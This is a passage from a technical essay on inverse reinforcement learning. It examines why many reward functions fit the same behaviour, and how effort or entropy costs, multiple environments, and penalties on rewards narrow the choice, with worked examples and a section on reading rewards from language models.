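r(s,a) = Ψ(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) Ψ(s′) − m(s,a).

Under this reward, taking action a and collecting Ψ afterwards is worth Ψ(s) − m(s,a). The highest value is Ψ(s), and only the observed action attains it, so Ψ satisfies Bellman's equation and the observed policy is optimal. The recipe rearranges what Skalse and colleagues call an optimality-preserving transformation. Ψ can be any function of the state, so the behaviour rules out very little. For example, let Ψ be 10 at home and 0 at the café, with a margin of 1 for each action she avoids. Setting out from home then gives a reward of 9, staying at home 4, staying at the café 0 and leaving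 the café −6. Being at home is much better than being at the café under this reward, but her best policy is still to walk to the café and stay there.

### Which data leave which ambiguity

Skalse and colleagues treat each kind of data as a function that takes a reward and returns what the observer would see. Two rewards tie if the function returns the same thing for both. They work out exactly which changes to the reward leave the data unchanged, assuming unlimited data and an agent that behaves as the observer's model assumes.

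Some of the results concern a noisily rational agent, which takes every action with some probability and favours better ones according to an exact formula with a known noise level. Others concern a person who compares two stretches of behaviour and judges which is better.

| What the observer has | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Values, margins and the division of reward between outcomes |
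| All the best actions, but only in states the agent visits | The same, and nearly everything about other states |
| All choice probabilities of a noisily rational agent | Potential shaping and the division of reward between outcomes |
| The total reward of every possible course of events from the start | Potential shaping with a potential of zero at the start, and rewards in unreachable places |
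| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Rewards for impossible transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | The scale of the reward, sometimes more, and rewards for impossible transitions |

An observer learns more from a person who makes mistakes than from one who never does. Someone who always prefers the better of two stretches reveals only their order, but someone who errs according to the formula does so more often when the two are close in value, so the error rate measures the gap. In the simplest version of the formula, choosing the better option 99 times in 100 implies a gap of 4.6, and choosing it 60 times in 100 implies a gap of 0.4. Real people rarely err according to the formula, and Skalse and colleagues warn that this method depends on the precise form of the noise and on having enough data to know each probability exactly.

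### The analogy as an argument

The hope that an effort cost could settle reward inference can be written as an argument:

1. Many movements achieve the same goal.
2. Adding a strictly convex effort cost leaves exactly one best movement.
3. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour.
4. Therefore, adding a cost term will reveal the agent's reward function.

The first and third premises are true. The second is true as long as the average of two solutions is also a solution, and this holds for reward inference. Amin and Singh restate a theorem by Ng and Russell on which rewards make a given policy optimal. The rewards must satisfy one linear inequality for each state and each alternative action. Each inequality requires that taking the alternative once and then returning to the policy is no better than following the policy throughout. If two rewards satisfy every inequality, so does their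 average. The reasoning about two fingers therefore applies here, and a strictly convex penalty on rewards has exactly one minimum among those that fit.

The analogy does give a unique answer, but the conclusion is that this answer is the *agent's* reward. Suppose that only the café payoff c is in doubt and that the observer picks the value with the smallest c² that fits the behaviour. She will pick 1.25 whether the café is really worth 2 or 50 to the woman. The three premises support selecting one reward. To conclude that it is the agent's, the observer needs a fourth premise, that the true reward is the one with the lowest penalty, and nothing in the first three supports that.

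The limb needs no such extra premise, because "solution" means something different there. A person who has to press with 10 newtons can split the force evenly or into 6 and 4. Every split that adds up to 10 does the task, so whichever of them an effort cost selects is correct. But if the woman on her way to the café has a reward function at all, she had it before the observer chose one for her. "She likes being in the café" and "she likes arriving at the café" fit her behaviour equally well, and at least one of them is wrong.

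Scientists who study movement are in the observer's position too. They want to know how people actually split the force between two fingers. Several costs each gave a unique answer, but the answers differed, so O'Sullivan and colleagues had to measure people's forces to choose between the costs. Even in motor control, then, where a cost can give the person moving a unique solution, the observer still has to work out which cost that person uses.

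Some ties between rewards are as harmless as ties between movements. A reward measured in dollars and the same reward measured in cents express the same preferences, so an observer can choose between them by convention. Amin and Singh call such ties representational, and they call a tie experimental if observing the agent in another environment could break it.

### Tied rewards in a changed environment

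Suppose the chance of rain on the way rises from 20 to 40 per cent in the café model. If the walk costs 1 in any weather, setting out is still worth 0.25, and the woman goes. If a dry walk costs nothing and rain costs 5, setting out is worth −1, and she stays at home. The two rewards were indistinguishable before the weather changed, but an observer who had picked the wrong one would now predict the wrong behaviour.

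Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger result. For any true reward, any two environments, and any choice of average payoffs wherever the two environments differ, there is another reward that ties with the true one in the first environment and has those payoffs in the second. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a robot on a grid. When the floor is slippery, heading right is best under both of two reward functions, but when the floor is dry, heading left is best under one of them.

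The theorem applies even when the environments differ only slightly, but it guarantees only that a misleading reward exists, and for small changes that reward has to be extreme. Suppose the chance of rain rises from 20 to 21 per cent, and we want a reward under which the walk now averages 10 instead of −1. The only one that also fits the old behaviour in this way gives the woman −221 on every dry walk and +879 whenever rain sends her back. Most observers would reasonably dismiss that reward, but they would be relying on their beliefs about people rather than on anything she did.

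The theorem also requires rewards that can depend on the outcome of an action. The difficulty remains even if an observer insists that the reward depend only on the state and the action, as it does in the original café model. Potential shaping gave an average reward of 0.6 for setting out from home, which the observer could record as a flat 0.6 for setting out. If a flood then closes the road, so that every walk ends back at home, the woman keeps setting out under the flat reward, whereas she stays in under the original one.

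Shaping can mislead even when it applies to actual transitions, if the agent's discount factor changes. In Skalse's example, an agent can go from the first of three places to the third directly or through the second. Suppose the reward for the first leg of the detour rises by 50 and the reward for the second falls by 100. With a discount factor of 0.5, the detour's total changes by 50 − 0.5 × 100 = 0, so nobody could detect the difference. With a discount factor of 0.6, the total changes by −10, which may be enough to make the agent take the direct route. Skalse proves that data unaffected by potential shaping cannot guarantee the right behaviour under a different discount factor, except in the trivial case where the agent's actions do not affect where it goes.

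Watching the agent in a changed environment can also help the observer. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, has a small reward too, and the agent passes through it when it lies on a shortest path to x. When the walls are moved, the agent's route in one new maze shows that y is also rewarding. In another, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

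They tested this on simulated mazes of 100 squares, in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. An observer who saw only one maze had to use a rule to choose among the rewards that fit the behaviour. Of the many combinations of maze and penalty weight tried, the best still left an error of more than 5 on the worst square. When the observer chose each new maze to rule out as many rewards as possible, the error after 25 mazes was 0.27. With randomly chosen mazes, it was 0.97 at best. All of these methods used a selection rule at the end, but after 25 well-chosen mazes the rule had a much narrower range of rewards to choose from. The agents were simulated and optimal, and most human subjects would not have the patience for this procedure.

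An observer with complete control over the environment could in theory do better still. Amin and Singh describe a procedure that first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs of states. For each remaining state, it then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. The odds at which the agent is indifferent give the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The procedure identifies the reward to any desired accuracy, up to an additive constant and a scale factor, and needs no cost term.

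### If the aim is only to imitate

An engineer who only wants a robot to copy the demonstrator's behaviour in the same environment might object that the demonstrator's true reward doesn't matter to her, because any of the tied rewards will do.

This is a good objection, and Abbeel and Ng built a method around it in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). Their learner performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own reward, without necessarily recovering that reward. Skalse and colleagues make the idea precise. Ties are harmless if any two rewards that would produce the same data would also produce the same result in the intended use. This condition holds when the data consist of all the best actions in every state and the reward is used to compute a best policy for the same environment. For example, a robot rewarded for being in the café and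 a robot rewarded for arriving there will both walk there and stay.

But a reward of zero everywhere also makes the observed policy optimal, and a robot trained on it might stand in the hallway all day. Skalse and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the demonstrator sometimes takes each of her best actions. An indifferent woman would then sometimes stay at home, so the observer could tell that a woman who never does is not indifferent. Skalse's thesis shows that this assumption is necessary. If the demonstrator takes only some of her best actions, two rewards can produce the same data and still have different sets of optimal policies, even in the original environment.

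The engineer could train the robot to copy the actions directly, without inferring a reward. The usual reason for inferring one is that, as Arora and Doshi argue, following Russell, a reward transfers better than a policy when the environment changes slightly. Abbeel and Ng similarly call the reward function the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task. But when the environment changes, tied rewards can favour different behaviour. If the robot only has to imitate in a fixed environment, the ties are harmless, but there is also much less reason to infer a reward.

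### If the agent really does minimise effort

A defender of the analogy might reply that the effort cost was meant to describe people, not to break ties arbitrarily. If people really do minimise effort, an observer who knows the cost has extra evidence.

Suppose someone chooses how hard to push a cart. A push of x brings a benefit of bx and has an effort cost of ½kx². Her best push maximises bx − ½kx², and setting the derivative to zero gives x = b/k. If an observer knows that k is 2 and sees a push of 3, then b must be 6. The effort cost makes it possible for the observer to identify the benefit.

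The observer can work out b from the push because the person with the cart can push a little harder for a slightly larger benefit, so every value of b produces a different push. This also depends on k really being 2. The uniqueness of the best push is not enough by itself. The woman on her way to the café also had a unique best policy and a known effort cost, but her café payoff could still be anything above 1.25. She could only walk or stay, so most changes in the payoff made no difference to what she did.

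Several things can prevent her from recovering the benefit. If she does not know k, she cannot tell a benefit of 6 with k = 2 from a benefit of 30 with k = 10, because both produce a push of 3. If the benefit need not be proportional to the push, she can infer from a push of 3 only how fast the benefit is rising at that point, not its value elsewhere. And if the person is not minimising effort, as de Rugy and colleagues' participants apparently were not, the formula will still return a number, but it may not reflect the benefit.

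An accurate model of the agent may also rule out some of the tied rewards without leaving only one. Cao and colleagues study agents whose objective includes an entropy term, which rewards them for keeping their choices unpredictable. With this term, the researchers can describe exactly which rewards lead to a given policy, but there are still many. To narrow them down further, the observer needs to see the agent act on the same reward under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

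Whether a cost term can do more than select among tied rewards therefore depends on where it enters. If it is part of the agent's objective, as it is for the person pushing the cart, it is a claim about the agent. The observer may know this cost in advance or may have to infer it together with the reward. The cost can instead enter the observer's own scoring of candidate rewards, as c² did. It then expresses her preference among explanations, and the agent need not find anything costly.

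## A cost on behaviour inside the agent's objective

An effort cost needs a baseline, which is what the agent does when she makes no effort. In one widely used model, the baseline is picking actions at random, and the effort cost rises as the agent becomes more selective.

### The entropy cost

In this model the agent maximises the discounted sum of r(s,a) + λH, where H is the entropy of her choice in the current state:

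H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s).

The sum runs over actions, the logarithm is natural, and λ is a positive number. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. With k actions it is highest, at log k, when all of them are equally likely. Researchers usually call λH a bonus for varied behaviour, but a line of algebra turns it into a cost:

λH = λ log k − λ Σ π(a|s) log [π(a|s) / (1/k)].

The first term is a constant. The sum in the second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy is from random choice. It is zero for random choice and positive for any other policy. With two actions and λ = 1, the penalty is 0.193 per step for an agent who stays where she is with probability 0.8, and 0.693 for one who always stays.

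This is an odd sort of effort cost, since it penalises the agent for acting consistently, whichever actions she favours. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) treats it as a model of bounded rationality. Economists derive the same choice probabilities from payoffs that the observer cannot see.

Let v(s) be the value of state s, now counting the cost as well as the reward, and let Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′) be the value of taking action a now and choosing optimally afterwards. The best policy and its value are then

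π(a|s) = exp[(Q(s,a) − v(s))/λ] and v(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ).

The noisily rational agent of the previous section follows exactly this formula. She settles on the best action as λ shrinks and approaches random choice as λ grows.

The entropy cost is strictly convex in the probabilities, so for a single decision the argument about two fingers applies unchanged: if two policies tied, their average would beat both. The argument does not carry over directly to sequences of decisions, because averaging the probabilities of two policies does not average how often the agent ends up in each state. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) instead describes a policy by the share of discounted time the agent spends on each action in each state. The average of two achievable sets of shares is also achievable. The paper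 proves that a strictly convex cost on the probabilities stays strictly convex in these shares, so the best set of shares is unique.

With such a cost, the agent has a single best policy for any given reward. If she gets the same reward for everything, only the cost matters, and her best policy is to choose at random. A constant reward therefore cannot explain behaviour that is not random. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) presents this as the main advantage of such costs. A robot given the inferred reward and the same cost will also copy the observed policy instead of idling in the hallway, because no other policy is equally good.

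However, the observer has ruled out indifference by assumption. Under this model, someone who has no preferences but stays put 80 per cent of the time out of habit would look like someone who prefers staying.

### The rewards that remain

Which rewards fit a policy once the agent pays this cost? Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a complete answer. Taking the logarithm of the formula for π(a|s) and solving for the reward gives

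r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′).

Every reward that fits the policy must have this form, where v is that reward's value function. Their first theorem shows the converse, that for *any* function v of the state, the formula gives a reward that fits the policy and has v as its value function.

To check this, put the reward back into Q. The terms in future values cancel, which leaves Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s). The value equation then gives

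λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ) = λ log [exp(v(s)/λ) Σ π(a|s)] = v(s),

because the probabilities add up to 1. So v solves the value equation.

It is also the only solution. Suppose that V were another, and let g = (V − v)/λ. Substituting V into the equation gives

exp g(s) = Σ π(a|s) exp[γ Σ p(s′|s,a) g(s′)].

At the state where g takes its smallest value, m, every average of g on the right is at least m, so m ≥ γm. Since γ is below 1, m cannot be negative. By the same reasoning, the largest value of g cannot be positive. Hence g is zero everywhere and V equals v.

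In the earlier recipe for an agent without this cost, the observer could also choose a margin for each action that the agent avoids. With the entropy cost, the choice probabilities determine these margins. If the agent takes one action with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, the first is better by λ log 4, or 1.386 when λ = 1. The observer can now choose only the function of the state, which amounts to potential shaping with −v as the potential.

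Cao and colleagues confirm this by counting. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n free. One of these is harmless, since adding the same amount to v in every state only adds a constant to the reward, but the other n − 1 can matter.

All this assumes that the observer knows λ. If she doubles λ, every reward she infers doubles too (with v scaled to match), and she can't determine which scale is right, however much behaviour she observes.

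In a simulation, Cao and colleagues drew a reward and a set of transition probabilities at random for 10 states and 5 actions, with λ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.95. They gave the learner the exact transition probabilities and the exact optimal policy, so there was no sampling error. From six random starting points, the learner searched for a reward and a value function that reproduced the policy. It matched the policy to within about one part in ten thousand, but the rewards it found were wrong. There were 50 unknown rewards, and the policy supplied only 40 independent numbers, which left 10 degrees of freedom.

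### One policy, two rewards

A model with two states, A and B, is small enough to work through by hand. In each state the agent can stay or switch to the other state, and both actions always succeed. She stays with probability 0.8 wherever she is. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. Two choices of v give these rewards:

| Values chosen for A and B | Stay in A | Switch from A | Stay in B | Switch from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
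| 0 and 0 | −0.223 | −1.609 | −0.223 | −1.609 |
| 10 and 0 | 0.777 | 8.391 | −0.223 | −10.609 |

The first row contains the logarithms of 0.8 and 0.2, and it describes an agent who mildly prefers to stay put. The agent in the second row gets a large reward for leaving A and a large penalty for leaving B, yet she also stays in A 80 per cent of the time. If she leaves now, she gets 8.391 and lands in B, which is worth 0. If she stays, she gets 0.777 and is still in A, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 after discounting, for a total of 9.777. Staying is better by 1.386, as in the first row.

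Now suppose a door jams, so that trying to switch leaves the agent where she is. Both actions then lead to the same place, and only the immediate rewards matter. Under the first reward she still stays in A with probability 0.8, but under the second she tries to switch from A with probability 0.9995. Two observers with the same perfect data and the same correct model of the agent's cost could therefore make these different predictions.

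The remaining freedom can even change the inferred size of the agent's ordinary effort cost. Cao and colleagues also study agents whose reward is quadratic. Suppose an agent steers a quantity s by pushing with force a, and each push adds a to s. Her pushes scatter with variance ½ around a rule proportional to s. With λ = 1, log π equals minus the squared deviation from her rule, plus a constant. If the observer sets v to zero, the inferred reward contains an effort cost of a². If the observer instead sets v(s) = −s², with γ = 0.9, the effort cost drops to 0.1a² and the other terms change to compensate. Both rewards are quadratic and both fit, so the observer cannot tell from her pushes alone whether she finds pushing hard or easy.

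### Strict convexity is not enough

Strictly convex costs other than entropy can leave the observer knowing less about the reward. In an example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2023 paper, an agent chooses once between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2. With an entropy cost and λ = 1, she takes the second action with probability 0.88. An observer can recover the difference between the rewards from this probability, since log(0.88/0.12) is about 2.

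Suppose the cost is instead half the sum of the squared probabilities. For a gap of d between the rewards, the best probability for the second action is (1 + d)/2, capped at 1. With a gap of 2 she therefore always takes the second action, as she would with a gap of 1 or 50. Although the cost is strictly convex and her best policy is unique, the observer learns only that the gap is at least 1, much as the observer learned only that the café payoff was above 1.25.

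As the probability of an action falls towards zero, the slope of the entropy cost grows without limit, so the agent always gives every action some probability. Every change in the gap therefore changes her behaviour. The slope of the squared cost stays finite, so a large enough gap reduces an action's probability to zero, and further increases in the gap have no effect on her behaviour. An external limit on behaviour can also hide changes in the gap, even under an entropy cost. If a safety rule caps the probability of the second action at 0.75, an agent with a gap of 2 chooses it with probability 0.75, and so does an agent with any other gap above log 3, or about 1.10.

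The choice of cost matters even when the agent uses every action. Jeon and colleagues give a formula for a reward that fits a policy under any cost of this family. For the squared cost it reduces to

r(s,a) = π(a|s) − ½ Σ π(a′|s)².

For the agent who stays with probability 0.8, this gives 0.46 for staying and −0.14 for switching, a gap of 0.6. The entropy cost gave a gap of 1.386 for the same behaviour. A change of units cannot reconcile the two costs, because the ratio between their gaps depends on the policy. If the agent stayed with probability 0.9, the gaps would be 0.8 and 2.197, which is a different ratio. An observer who assumes the wrong cost still gets a definite answer and cannot detect the error from this one policy.

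### Watching the agent in a second environment

The jammed door made the two observers' predictions disagree, so watching what the agent does there would settle the matter. Let d be v(A) − v(B) with the door working. From the formula for the reward,

r(A, switch) − r(A, stay) = −1.386 + 0.9d.

When the door jams, the log odds that she tries to switch from A equal this difference. If she still stays with probability 0.8, the log odds are −1.386, so d = 0. If she tries to switch with probability 0.9995, the log odds are about 7.6, so d = 10. In both cases, the observer can now determine the reward up to a constant.

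She can also test her model. The corresponding difference in B is −1.386 − 0.9d, so the log odds in the two states must add up to −2.77. If the agent tried to switch half the time in both states, the log odds would add up to 0, and no reward would fit both environments. De Rugy and colleagues objected that data used to infer a cost cannot also test whether the behaviour is optimal. Here the second environment gives her more equations than she needs to find the reward, and the extra ones could show that the entropy cost is wrong.

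Cao and colleagues prove the general result. Both environments share one reward, so the observer can write it in terms of each environment's policy and value function, then subtract one expression from the other. This gives nk linear equations in 2n unknown values. If the equations determine those values up to the unavoidable constant, at most one reward fits both policies, up to a constant. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn this into a test that a computer can run on the transition probabilities before anyone observes the agent. The coefficients form a matrix with nk rows and 2n columns, and the reward can be identified up to a constant exactly when the matrix's rank, the number of linearly independent columns, is 2n − 1.

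A second discount factor can serve the same purpose without a change of environment, because an impatient agent gives more weight to immediate rewards. The two-state model passes Rolland and colleagues' test for this case. An agent who ignored the future would make the same choices as the agent behind the jammed door. When Cao and colleagues gave their learner a second policy, optimal for the same reward with a discount factor of 0.25, it recovered the reward up to a constant from all six starting points, apart from small numerical errors.

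Few people have two discount factors, but a deadline can have a similar effect. Nothing follows the last step, so the agent's choice there reveals the immediate rewards, and her choice one step earlier reveals how she values what comes next. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour before a deadline identifies the reward up to a constant if the reward does not change over time, the observer knows any payoff at the end, and the agent's actions affect her path in enough different ways. Two steps are enough in the two-state model.

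Rolland and colleagues ran their test on 100 randomly generated environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and all of them passed. A grid of 100 squares, in which the agent's moves missed their intended square at two different rates, also passed.

An observer needs far more than two environments when the agent always takes the best action. Amin and Singh prove that the number of environments in their procedure grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the accuracy required, but it is still about 20 for 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01. The observer needs more because each choice by such an agent gives only a yes-or-no answer, whereas a choice probability gives a number.

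### Ambiguity that does no harm

Some ambiguity remains no matter how many environments we observe the agent in. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the state includes something that evolves on its own, such as the weather. Suppose the woman on her way to the café enjoys sunshine. Adding 5 to her reward on every sunny day doesn't change what she does, because she can't affect the weather. An observer will never learn about this bonus from her choices and will rarely need to know about it, though it would matter if she could move to a sunnier city.

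Rolland and colleagues therefore give a second test, which determines only whether the inferred reward will produce the best policy in one particular new environment. It will if observing an agent in that environment would not have narrowed the range of possible rewards any further. They tried this on a grid with 400 states, each combining a square with a wind direction. Observing four agents facing different winds was not enough to identify the reward, but any reward that fitted the behaviour of all four gave the best policy under a new pattern of wind.

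In a standard economic model of a firm that invests under changing productivity, the rank was 552, below the 799 required for identification. Even so, the firm's behaviour at two levels of volatility was enough to predict its behaviour at a third, much higher level. Knowing that the reward was a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment made it possible to recover the weights exactly.

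Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove that an observer must identify the reward up to a constant if it is to work in *every* nearby environment. Their result applies to costs that, like entropy, become infinitely steep as an action's probability approaches zero.

### How different the environments must be

The rank test gives only a yes or a no, and a yes can mislead when data are finite. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) describe an agent with two states, one good and one bad, who gets a reward of 1 for each step in the good state and 0 in the bad one. In the first environment, she moves to the bad state with probability 0.75 whatever she does. In the second, she also has almost no control, since one action, taken in the bad state, raises her chance of staying there by a small amount β.

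With so little influence, she acts almost at random, and she would do the same if the reward for the good state were −1. The two environments pass the rank test for any β above zero. But with β = 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9, she avoids the harmful action in the bad state about 51 per cent of the time under the true reward and about 49 per cent under the reversed one. The observer would need thousands of choices to tell the two rewards apart.

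If she picks the reversed reward, the error becomes obvious once the agent can control which state it is in. In a third environment, the agent can choose to stay in the good state or leave it, and always returns after one step away. The agent leaves 34 per cent of the time under the true reward and 64 per cent under the reversed one.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes or no with an angle. Each environment has its own set of shaping changes that leave behaviour there unaffected, and adding a constant belongs to all of these sets. The rank test asks whether two environments share any other change. The angle, θ, measures how close they come to sharing one, and it is zero when they do. Suppose that each observed agent falls short of optimal under the inferred reward by at most ε. Then a policy trained on that reward falls short under the true reward, in any environment, by at most

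Cε / sin²(θ/2),

where C depends on the cost and the size of the problem. When θ is small, halving it multiplies the bound by four.

For the entropy cost, C grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ) and rises steeply as λ shrinks and behaviour becomes more predictable. In the two-state model, for example, an agent behind the jammed door chooses to stay in A about once in 2,000 steps if d = 10 and about once in 12,000 if d = 12, so the observer must count very rare events to tell the two apart. The bound covers the worst case, and the researchers do not know how tight it is.

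Their experiments support the general pattern. They inferred a reward from two simulated agents on a windy grid, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind, using between a thousand and a million demonstrations from each. They then tested the reward with a south wind, and with no wind but rearranged controls. The reward transferred better when the training winds were stronger, because stronger winds made the two training environments more different.

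But they also prove that an observer who has watched only one environment faces only a small loss in a new one if the two are close enough and she can limit how far apart the candidate rewards are. This fits the earlier example in which a one-point rise in the chance of rain could badly mislead an observer only if the woman's rewards were extreme.

### Reading a reward off a language model

Engineers often train a language model with a reward for good responses and a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. The reference model is then the baseline behaviour, in place of random choice. If x is the prompt, y a whole response and β the weight of the penalty, the best policy is

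π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues built a popular training method on this formula in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). People usually compare two responses to the same prompt, so the unknown last term cancels, and engineers can fit the model to the comparisons without training a separate reward model.

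The engineers are in a much better position than the observer of the two-state agent. The response is a single decision with nothing after it, so the free function of the state reduces to one unknown number per prompt. The engineers can also compute the model's probabilities directly instead of estimating them from its behaviour. Suppose that β = 0.1 and that training raised the probability of one response to a prompt from 0.01 to 0.04 and lowered that of another from 0.02 to 0.01. The first response then has a higher reward than the second, by 0.1 × log 8, or about 0.21. The engineers could use these reward differences to train a second model with a different reference model, and the unknown number would again not affect the result.

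It does matter when someone compares scores between prompts. If the reference model answers an easy sum correctly with probability 0.99, training can raise that probability by a factor of only 1.01, so the first term of the formula is at most 0.001. A correct answer to a hard problem whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.5 scores 0.39, even though the reward for the two answers may have been the same.

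The larger ambiguity returns if the engineers ask which *part* of a response earned the reward. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so each token is an action and the text so far is the state. Without discounting, the reward for each token is its log ratio times β, plus the value of the text before it, minus the value of the text after it. In the total, all these values cancel except the prompt's. If three tokens score 0.1, 0 and 0.3, their rewards could equally well have been 0.4, 0 and 0. The total for the finished response is the same, but a half-written draft would get a different score.

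Imitation alone is enough to obtain a reward of this kind. Many models learn to imitate by making the demonstrated actions as probable as possible. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that this is equivalent to inferring a reward of the form β log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to each action and β is now the weight on entropy. In the two-state example, this is the row with both values set to zero. Any imitator therefore has a reward that explains it, but that reward contains no information beyond the imitator's own probabilities.

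More demonstrations would not help choose among the rewards that fit. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the weights falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. But they measure that error by how much it affects the fit, so a change in the weights that doesn't affect behaviour counts as no error.

The formula for language models also assumes that training reached the exact optimum. If engineers stop training early, the probabilities have moved only part of the way there, and the formula gives smaller reward differences between responses than the true ones. The reward had no direct influence on the probabilities of responses that the model never produced in training. For those responses, the ratio depends on how the network generalised, but the formula still converts it into a reward.

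## A penalty on the reward itself

An observer who has seen the agent in only one environment can still arrive at a single reward function by penalizing each candidate for its size, as theories of motor control penalize each movement for its effort. She keeps the one with the smallest penalty among those that fit the observed behavior.

### Large margins and small rewards

Ng and Russell proposed rules of this kind in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and called them heuristics. They looked for the reward that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. In each state, the observer subtracts the value of the best other action from the value of the observed action. She then looks for the reward that gives the largest sum of these differences over all states.

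Multiplying every reward by 10 also multiplies the margins by 10, so their total has no maximum unless the observer limits the size of the rewards. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) address this with a cap, Rmax, on any single reward and a penalty equal to the sum of the absolute rewards times an adjustable weight, w. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that the penalty encourages rewards of zero in all but a few states, and that a larger weight gives a simpler reward. The problem is linear, so a computer can solve it efficiently.

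Suppose that in the café model only the payoff c for staying at the café is in doubt, and that Rmax is 10. At home, setting out beats staying by 0.44c − 0.56. At the café, staying beats leaving by 1.56c + 1.56. The observer therefore maximises

2c + 1 − w|c|

over the payoffs that fit, which run from 1.25 to 10. If w is below 2 she gets 10, and if w is above 2 she gets 1.25. No weight singles out the woman's actual payoff of 2, because a linear objective goes to the edge of the range, just as a linear cost put the whole load on one finger. The answer of 1.25 also has a practical drawback. At that payoff setting out is no better than staying at home, so a robot trained on it might never leave the flat.

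With a squared penalty, wc², the best payoff is 1/w whenever that lies in the range. This gives the right answer if w is 0.5, but the observer can get any other payoff in the range by choosing a different w.

### Penalties in the two-state example

The agent with two states, A and B, incurs an entropy cost and stays where she is with probability 0.8. Many rewards fit her behaviour exactly, and the table shows scores for four of them.

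| Stay in A | Switch from A | Stay in B | Switch from B | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values | Non-zero entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.693 | −0.693 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 1.92 | 2.77 | 4 |
| 0 | −1.386 | 0 | −1.386 | 3.84 | 2.77 | 2 |
| 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 | 0 | 3.84 | 2.77 | 2 |
| 0.139 | 0 | 0 | −2.634 | 6.96 | 2.77 | 2 |

The sum of squares is strictly convex, so it has only one minimum, at rewards of 0.693 for staying and −0.693 for switching. It splits the gap of 1.386 evenly around zero, much as it split 10 newtons evenly between two fingers.

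The sum of absolute values gives a range of rewards the same score, as the plain sum of forces did. Raising the value of A by 1 adds 0.1 to the reward for staying in A, adds 1 to the reward for switching from A and subtracts 0.9 from the reward for switching from B. As long as no reward for staying is negative and no reward for switching is positive, the absolute values change by 0.1, −1 and 0.9, so their sum stays the same. Every reward in this range scores 2.77, including the lopsided one in the last row. Behind the jammed door, an agent with that reward would try to switch from A 47 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent under the other three.

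Counting non-zero entries doesn't identify a single reward either. Every reward that fits has at least two, and six have exactly two. These six include "switching costs 1.386" and "staying is worth 1.386", which differ only by a constant. The constant doesn't affect behavior in a task that never ends, but it does if the agent gets a third action, quitting for good, with a reward of zero and nothing afterwards. If switching costs 1.386, she quits on about one step in 17. If staying is worth 1.386, she quits on about one step in ten million, because every further step is now worth having. Under the least-squares reward, she quits on about one step in 10,000.

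### How the reward is written down

The least-squares answer also depends on the observer's notation. So far she has recorded one number for staying and one for switching, but she could instead record a payoff for being in a state and an extra payoff for switching out of it. These two numbers carry the same information, but minimizing the sum of their squares gives 0 for being in either state and −1.386 for switching. If she records a payoff for being in a state and an extra payoff for *staying*, she gets 0 and 1.386, which is a third reward for the same agent under the same penalty.

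The number of non-zero entries also changes with the notation. A reward of 1.386 for staying has two non-zero entries in the original notation. In the notation with an extra payoff for switching, the same reward has four, because each state has a payoff of 1.386 and switching from it has an extra payoff of −1.386.

Dividing the finger forces by strength changed the best split in a similar way, but researchers could check that result against what people did. The observer of the two-state agent cannot do this, because all the rewards predict the behaviour she has already seen.

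### A penalty as a belief

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), gave penalties a more principled meaning. The observer starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the rewards the agent might have, and Bayes' rule combines it with the evidence:

probability of R given the behaviour ∝ probability of the behaviour given R × prior probability of R.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. A Gaussian prior centred on zero, with standard deviation σ, then adds a squared penalty, −r²/2σ², for each reward r. A Laplacian prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, adds a penalty proportional to |r|. A narrower prior gives a heavier penalty. Ramachandran and Amir prove that when the policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's rule returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse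 Reinforcement Learning* (2011), identify the priors that match several later methods, including a Gaussian prior for one that maximises margins and a uniform prior for the maximum-entropy method.

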